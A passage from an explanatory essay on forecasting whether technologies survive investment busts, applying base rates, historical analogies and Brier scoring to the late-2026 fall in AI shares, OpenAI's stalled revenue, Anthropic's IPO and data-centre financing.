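The last column stays the same because The Economist's estimate fixes it, and only the starting point changes. A trough raises the estimated chance of success if fewer than 20 of the other 50 technologies succeeded, leaves it unchanged if exactly 20 did, and lowers it if more did. The Economist says that "lots of tech" spreads without a bust, which suggests that the lower rows are more realistic. Counting solar power as a recovery instead would move the ratio slightly towards 1.

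The fair comparison for a technology in a trough is with other technologies that boomed. Gartner's charts leave out thousands of inventions that nobody ever got excited about, and including them would make a trough look like a better sign. If 100 more technologies had faded without a trough, only 50 of 200 would have succeeded, and learning of a trough would raise the chance of success from 25% to 40%. But the chance would rise because a trough shows that people once had high hopes for the technology, which anyone who watched the boom already knew.

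These ratios are also fairly close to 1, so a trough on its own should probably move a forecast only a little. It would take a ratio of 9 to raise an even chance to 90%, or a ratio of 1/9 to lower it to 10%. Gartner's trough is a low point in expectations, so a fall in share prices could have a different ratio.

### What a single recovery proves

One recovery, such as the internet's, is enough to refute the claim that a crash proves a technology worthless. Adding railways and video games does not strengthen the refutation.

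We can't tell how likely recovery is from a few examples of technologies that recovered after a bust. Suppose 200 technologies have gone bust. If 60% of them recovered, there are 120 recoveries to choose from, and if only 10% did, there are still 20. An optimist looking for five good examples will find them either way.

If five busts were drawn at random and all five technologies recovered, that would be very good evidence that recovery is common. With a recovery rate of 60%, all five would recover in about 8% of such samples. With a rate of 10%, that would happen in one sample in 100,000. The result would therefore favour the higher rate by nearly 7,800 to 1, provided the cases were independent. If an optimist cited the same five cases, how much they proved would depend on how the optimist had chosen them.

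Case studies are still useful. Geddes calls them ideal for finding out in detail how something happens and for suggesting what might have caused it, but she thinks they can't test the theories they suggest. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article about selection bias in political science aimed partly at critics who oversimplify the problem, adds that researchers should worry about this bias even if they don't want to generalise. For example, saying that Nintendo's control of publishers caused the American video game recovery implies that the recovery would have been weaker without it, and the American case alone can't show whether that's true.

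### The case for using analogies anyway

The best argument for historical analogy is that someone who knows how a particular bust worked may be able to make a better prediction than a base rate would give. A base rate counts WAP and the internet as one case each and describes neither well, while well-matched cases can reveal mechanisms that a percentage leaves out. Critics of cherry-picked examples usually give this argument too little credit.

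What happens to a technology after a crash may depend on when the crash comes. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a boom in which temporary optimism raises share prices and pays for new equipment. If prices fall before companies have installed enough equipment, investment returns to its old, low level. If they fall later, investors lose money, but the equipment remains and wages end up higher. Britain's railways fit the second path fairly well, since companies went on opening lines for years after shares had peaked. The model doesn't show that any real boom has reached the point where enough equipment is installed, but it gives a reason to check how much of a buildout is finished when the money stops, which can't be learned from the share of past technologies that recovered.

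The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* compares ten hand-picked bubbles and identifies another mechanism, which is that the damage depends on who bears the losses. In the dot-com bust, many investors each lost a little, which limited the economic damage. In the British railway bust of the 1860s, banks held a large share of the bad loans and cut their lending, which made the downturn worse. The magazine also ranks the bubbles by likely severity, using a method it admits is "rough-and-ready". The ranking depends on which ten bubbles it picked, but the point about banks should hold elsewhere because it is clear why bad loans would lead banks to lend less.

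Matching two cases properly takes more than listing the features they share. The psychologists Gentner and Markman (1997) describe analogy as lining up the relations within one situation with those in another. In an example from The Systems Thinker's *How Is This Similar to That?*, wolves and rabbits resemble lynxes and hares because all four are mammals and because one animal in each pair hunts the other. Only the hunting helps to predict what will happen to the wolves if the rabbits die out. Similarly, knowing that railways and AI are both expensive and exciting doesn't help to predict what will happen to AI after a crash.

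An analogy needs to state how each step in the past case led to the next, and to identify a counterpart for each step in the new case. In the telecom bust, heavy borrowing and false traffic figures led to rival networks, then collapsing prices, and finally cheap cables and ducts for later companies. A boom in equipment that wears out in five years could match every step but the last, so the comparison would support a forecast of bankruptcies but not of cheap infrastructure. It also helps to look for cases where the same causes led to a different result.

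Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials to use history, recommended a similar method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011), they wanted people to write down the similarities between past and present, then the differences, and only then the implications, and to do this for several past cases. Shortform, a site that summarises books, describes their example of the 1976 swine flu scare. American officials were so preoccupied with the deadly flu of 1918 that they neglected crucial differences, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that did not happen.

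Neustadt and May also told officials to check the history of the problem itself. In 1979 the Carter administration treated a Soviet brigade in Cuba as a new provocation, although it had been there since the early 1960s. The dispute helped to defeat an arms treaty. According to The New York Review of Books, the participants could have avoided it by asking when the brigade had arrived. Telecom investors in 1998 could similarly have asked how fast internet traffic had actually been growing. The answer, about 100% a year, would have helped them more than any comparison with railways.

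### A sounder way to forecast

Before looking at the outcomes, a forecaster first has to define the class of past cases, the measure of success and the deadline. This is hard with famous technologies because everyone already knows what happened to them. Old lists, such as stock-exchange records or Gartner's early charts, help because people compiled them without knowing the outcomes. The forecaster then has to include every case on the list, including those now forgotten.

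For the invented home-battery crash, two years after its peak, the class could be household products whose makers' shares fell at least 70% at some point between 1950 and 2010. A product could count as a success if more households used it ten years after the low than at the peak. If a search of old listings found 40 such products and 18 had succeeded, the base rate would be 45%.

The next step is to adjust the estimate using evidence about this technology. The number of households with a battery fell by only 2% during the bust. Suppose that use fell by less than 10% in 12 of the 18 past successes and 8 of the 22 failures. The likelihood ratio is (12 ÷ 18) ÷ (8 ÷ 22), or about 1.8, which raises the chance from 45% to 60%. Only 20 past cases had such steady use, so the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. It would also be a mistake to count every further piece of evidence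 as new, because some pieces, such as steady use and steady sales of replacement parts, are nearly the same fact.

Bubble warnings that appear in good years and bad have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they should hardly change a forecast. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a study that used language models to score 170 years of articles in The Economist for signs of a bubble. The study found that financial writers constantly publish warnings that turn out to be overblown. The intensity of the warnings compared with the magazine's own past was more informative. According to the researchers, it rose before several real crashes.

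Finally, the forecaster should publish the probability and score it when the deadline comes. Kedrosky admits that he underestimated how entangled the AI boom would become with government, but without a stated probability, nobody can tell how large that mistake was. In the battery example, a forecast of 60% earns a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.16 if the product succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. A forecast at the base rate of 45% would score about 0.30 if it succeeds and 0.20 if it fails. Comparing a few dozen such pairs of forecasts would begin to show whether the extra evidence was worth using.

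## Artificial intelligence in 2026 as a test of the argument

Railways and the internet are easy to explain in hindsight. The fall in AI shares in late 2026 is a fairer test of how useful the history is, because nobody knows yet how AI will turn out. By early December, share prices had dropped a long way, but investment had apparently not dropped at all.

### What fell

Chip stocks peaked in June and the wider market in early October. On November 22, Mackintosh compared how far seven technology companies' shares had fallen from their highs in 2000 and in 2026.

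| Company | Fall by the end of 2000 | Fall by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall was similar in both years, at 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026, but Mackintosh chose companies from the dot-com era that still exist. His list therefore leaves out every company that the earlier bust destroyed, as well as newer ones such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. The earlier bust was also still at an early stage at the end of 2000, when the Nasdaq index had fallen by about half. The index then lost more than half of its remaining value before reaching its low in October 2002.

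The overall market fell much less than these seven companies. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 12% below its high in Mackintosh's comparison. By December 4 it had recovered to about 7% below its high, based on the closing figure in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

The Nasdaq 100, which contains more technology companies, was 20% below its record at one point on November 25. Six chip companies accounted for over 60% of that fall, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. The index closed at 26,895 on December 4, according to APA's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende* (2026). That was about 15% below its autumn high of roughly 31,500, a figure from *Nasdaq 100* (2026), an article on a German financial site.

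Nvidia's shares are a poor guide to what investors think of AI, because the company had troubles of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12. When he returned on November 23, the shares rose 31% in a day, which would have cut the 48% fall to about 32%, although nobody had learned anything new that day about what AI could do or who would pay for it. The shares then fell again, and lost another 8% on December 4 after a report that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late. The US financial regulator was looking into possible accounting problems (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*), and senators had questioned Huang about chips that ended up in China.

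Interest rates were also rising. The American government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and investors expected the central bank to raise rates again in December. Higher rates make profits in the distant future worth less today, which hurts the shares of fast-growing companies most.

Even so, doubts about AI's profits seem to explain much of the fall. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell on December 4, even though the index lost 1.5%. That fits poorly with Pástor and Veronesi's model, under which AI shares should have been moving more closely with the rest of the market.

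Some analysts used history to calm investors. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a study by the broker E*Trade of the 14 times since 1983 that the S&P 500 first closed at least 10% below a record. Five of them turned into bear markets, which are falls of 20% or more. That gives a base rate of 36%, though with so few cases the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way. The rate is useful to someone who owns the whole index but much less useful to someone who owns AI shares, because the 14 cases had many different causes.

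### Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, in the middle of the fall. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first public share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The offer price of $83 valued the company at $1.41 trillion, so the new shareholders bought a little under 6% of it.

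Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They lost about 9% the next day and had dropped below $83 by November 24. On December 4 they rose 4% while most AI shares fell, and briefly reached their highest price since the debut (Associated Press, 2026, *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street*).

In December 1982 the game publisher Imagic had to cancel its share sale within days of Atari's bad news. Anthropic, by contrast, raised a record sum from its share sale six weeks after the market's peak, so investors had clearly not given up on AI. But the sale is no reason to expect share prices to hold up, because Greenwood and colleagues found that companies issued more new shares in run-ups that ended in a crash than in those that did not.

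Other AI companies were having more trouble raising money. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had to offer 8.3% interest on $32 billion of debt, or about $2.7 billion a year. One analyst Lichtenberg quotes took this as a sign that lenders were turning away from weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave.

In early December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, which is the most important news for the argument. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, or a little over $4 billion a month. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% short of its fourth-quarter target. The report attributed this to slower demand from both businesses and consumers. OpenAI reportedly believes the broader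 trend is still strong.

OpenAI's two months of flat revenue could have several explanations. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, thought demand had probably shifted rather than collapsed, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing well. Revenue can also stay flat while use grows. If OpenAI's average price fell by 20% and its customers used 25% more, its revenue would not change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Pessimists can reply that the internet's users, sales and traffic all kept growing after 2000, so a stall at one of AI's two best-known companies is a worse sign than anything in those figures. This is a fair point, but it would be much stronger if the two companies' combined revenue had stopped growing.

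### Which past case does AI resemble?

AI resembles different cases depending on which of the four measures one looks at.

| Measure | AI by early December 2026 | Closest past case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Several leading shares had fallen by about half | The internet at the end of 2000 | The wider market had fallen less |
| Firms | The leading companies were still in business | Dot-coms in 2000, before most of the closures | A few very large companies pay for much of the buildout |
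| Investment | Still rising, judging by chip sales | British railways in 1847 | Buyers can cancel chips they have ordered |
| Use | Probably still growing, though OpenAI's revenue had stalled | The internet from 2000 to 2002 | Every use costs the seller money |

Nvidia's revenue is the evidence on investment, because Nvidia mostly sells equipment that other companies invest in. Its revenue in the quarter to late October was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). But the quarter ended before most of the fall in share prices, and customers had ordered many of the chips sold in it months earlier. Railway construction peaked two years after railway shares did, so high chip sales in late 2026 are weak evidence about investment in 2027 or 2028.

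A data-centre owner can open one building and put off the next, unlike a railway company with a half-built line. If AI investment falls, it should therefore fall faster and further than railway investment did, but leave less waste from unfinished construction.

The comparison of firms may change quickly. Most dot-com closures came well after the Nasdaq's peak, so the survival of AI's leading companies two months after the market's high shows very little. In the video game crash, Atari had most of the market, and people took its collapse as a sign that video games themselves had failed. If OpenAI got into serious trouble while Anthropic and Google kept growing, people could easily make the same mistake about AI.

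### Whether demand is ahead of the building

Warren and Gildea think that AI companies, unlike those in past busts, have so far not built ahead of paying customers. They base this on the estimate that revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. This is the best argument that AI in 2026 is unlike telecom in 2000, when capacity had far outgrown demand.

The estimate comes with the condition that revenue grows 64% a year, because it also has to cover the many more data centres that companies have committed to over the next two years. That growth would multiply revenue by about 2.7 in two years. If "cover" means that revenue exactly equals the yearly cost, this implies that the yearly cost will rise to nearly four times its present level (1.43 × 2.69 = 3.85). The table shows the effect of slower or faster growth.

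| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after two years (now = 100) | Share of yearly cost covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 37% |
| 30% | 169 | 63% |
| 64% | 269 | 100% |
| 100% | 400 | 149% |

Growth of 30% a year would leave more than a third of the cost unpaid, though it would be excellent in almost any other industry. Warren and Gildea point out that companies could avoid some of the shortfall by cancelling orders for undelivered chips. That would protect the buyers but shift the bust to Nvidia and the other chipmakers.

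The source of the revenue also matters. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle, reportedly over about five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire annualised revenue in November 2026. If OpenAI pays part of the bill with investors' money, those payments depend on investors continuing to fund it. Oracle's shares fell 9.5% on the day after the report about OpenAI's revenue, which suggests that shareholders saw the connection. Some of the 143% may therefore come from money invested in an AI company, and a crash could remove it.

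The companies building data centres also have less of their own money to spend. For years the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of profits, which made the AI boom much safer than the telecom boom. In the third quarter of 2026, AI spending turned cash flow negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, according to 凤凰网. These companies are still very profitable and can borrow easily, so they are in far less danger than Global Crossing was, but they will now have to find some of the money elsewhere or build less.

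Nvidia has also invested billions of dollars in other AI companies and guaranteed some of their obligations. In the telecom boom, equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products, and lost both the sales and the loans when those customers failed. Nvidia could likewise lose both sales and the money it has invested or guaranteed if the companies it backs fail.

### Kedrosky's account

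Kedrosky is more pessimistic than Warren and Gildea. He compares AI with canals, railroads, electrification and fibre, which all attracted more money than anyone could justify and caused huge losses, although the assets were often useful later. He also thinks the four forces behind the AI boom (government, technology, real estate and credit) speed up events and create many ways to fail. People in each area can act sensibly while their combined actions produce a result none of them expected.

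In November 2026, opponents of new data centres won several races in the American midterm elections, President Trump threatened a heavy tax on American companies that build data centres abroad, and borrowing costs rose. None of these depends on whether customers want AI. Even if Warren and Gildea are right about demand, the buildout could still stop because builders can't get permits or loans.

Kedrosky's list of possible failures doesn't establish how likely a bust is. If each of the four areas independently had a 15% chance of causing a bust within two years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. At 5% each, it would be 19%. The account is a good reason to raise an estimate that considers only revenue, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate by how much.

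The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Warren and Gildea acknowledge that AI shares two traits with past busts: pure plays and a buildout that depends on outside money, much of it debt. Kedrosky accepts that the assets may eventually be useful. The accounts differ mainly on whether strong demand today can keep the financing safe.

### Chips don't last like track or fibre

AI chips will not last nearly as long as railway track or telecom ducts. Large technology companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. In 2025, Amazon shortened that period from six years to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI development. In November of that year, the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years would be more realistic.

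However, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in the same month that customers had booked all of its Nvidia chips from 2020. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, but customers probably would not rent five-year-old chips if they were useless. Computing power was scarce at the time, though. Old chips use more electricity for the same work, so in a glut their owners would switch them off first. A chip's working life therefore depends on demand as well as engineering.

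The 143% depends on how long the chips last. Suppose that chips make up 60% of a data centre's yearly cost when they last six years. If they last only four, their yearly cost rises by half, the total rises by 30%, and revenue covers 110% of it. If they last three years, revenue covers only 89%, and companies have been losing money on data centres that seemed profitable.

Short-lived chips are also a problem for Smith's "Railroad Scenario". A railroad would still be usable if its customers took ten years to arrive, but most of the chips in service today would be worn out or obsolete by then, and someone would have to pay for new ones. The buildings and their power connections should last much longer and may turn out to be the equivalent of the telecom companies' spare ducts, though they are the smaller part of the cost.

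A glut of chips should end sooner than the glut of fibre did, because surplus chips would lose most of their value within a few years. If people still wanted AI, chipmakers could then get new orders well before 2040.

### AI companies and AI's abilities

AI models kept improving while AI shares fell. In March 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like environments. Humans could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On November 24 OpenAI released an AI-found solution to one of the biggest open problems in optimisation, a new kind of fast method for finding the best use of limited resources. AI shares fell that day, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026).

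According to Xinhua, GPT-6.2 got a muted response from customers and contributed to OpenAI's disappointing revenue. So a model can be a large technical advance and still disappoint commercially. Many customers may already have a model that is good enough for what they do, or may prefer a competitor's.

AI is also unlikely to vanish if its leading companies fail. Several developers, most of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download, and a user with suitable computers can keep running one after its developer closes. Somebody would still have to pay for the electricity, as Doctorow pointed out, but not for training the model again.

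Further progress is less secure. New models need a great deal of computing power, and the companies that pay for it depend on investors. In the AI winters, researchers lost funding for years. A severe bust could leave people with roughly the AI they had in 2026, at lower prices, but with much slower improvement after that. Whether this would count as AI lasting or failing depends on what someone had expected from it.

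Most predictions of AI's abilities have been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published on October 24, 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is more optimistic about AI than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

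Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July. This is good evidence against the claim that AI was empty hype, because customers paid more than careful outsiders had expected.

The forecasting record is weaker evidence about what happens next. All the forecasts covered the same 18 months of one boom, so their errors are closer to a single surprise than to many independent ones. A forecast of internet traffic made before 1995 would also have been far too low in 1996, and investors then went wrong by assuming the same growth would continue. Todd's review also came out before the worst of the fall and the news about OpenAI. And a forecaster can be right about revenue and still lose money on the shares if investors had already priced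 in even more revenue.

In January 2026, Gartner forecast that AI would spend the whole year in the trough of disillusionment, though it also expected worldwide AI spending to rise 44% that year, to about $2.5 trillion. Gartner was mostly describing the mood of corporate buyers, and its trough came before share prices peaked, with the S&P 500 reaching a record in October. An investor who treated the trough as a signal to buy shares that summer would have bought close to the peak.

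Gartner also predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. (An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.) Even if this came true, it would be weak evidence that companies were giving up on AI. Companies cancel many ordinary software projects too, so a forecaster would need to compare the 40% with the usual rate. A company might also cancel its own agent because it had found a better one to buy, which would increase its use of AI.

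### Four forecasts that could settle part of the argument

Optimists and pessimists could test their views by giving probabilities for the four statements below. The last three columns show the most likely result if the boom continues, if a financial bust occurs but AI lasts, and if AI itself disappoints.

| Statement | Deadline | Boom continues | Bust, but AI lasts | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
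| OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of at least $200 billion | December 31, 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together invest less in 2027 than in 2026 | Results published by March 2028 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Nasdaq 100 closes below 18,900 on any day | December 31, 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The share of American firms using AI, in the Census Bureau's regular survey, is at least a quarter higher than in December 2026 | December 31, 2029 | Yes | Yes | No |

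The revenue threshold is what the two companies' combined revenue would reach if it grew 64% a year from the $100 billion that Todd counted in July 2026. Combining their revenue keeps a customer's switch from one to the other from counting as a gain or loss for AI. The share-price threshold is 40% below the October high and about 30% below the close on December 4. Greenwood and colleagues counted a 40% fall as a crash. If the Census Bureau changes its question before the deadline, the forecast about use is void.

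The most likely results are not certain, so each side should state a probability instead of a yes or no. For instance, revenue could miss $200 billion because competition had made AI very cheap, which would be bad for investors and good for everyone else. Suppose an optimist gives the statement about use a 90% chance and a pessimist gives it 40%. If it comes true, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.36, and if it doesn't, they are 0.81 and 0.16. Lower scores are better, so either result would favour one of them.

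The results for revenue, investment and share prices will be known by early 2028, but in a bust they would look the same whether the technology was lasting or disappointing. Of the four statements, only the one about use can distinguish these cases, and it can't be tested until two years later. Many people will probably say the argument is over before then.
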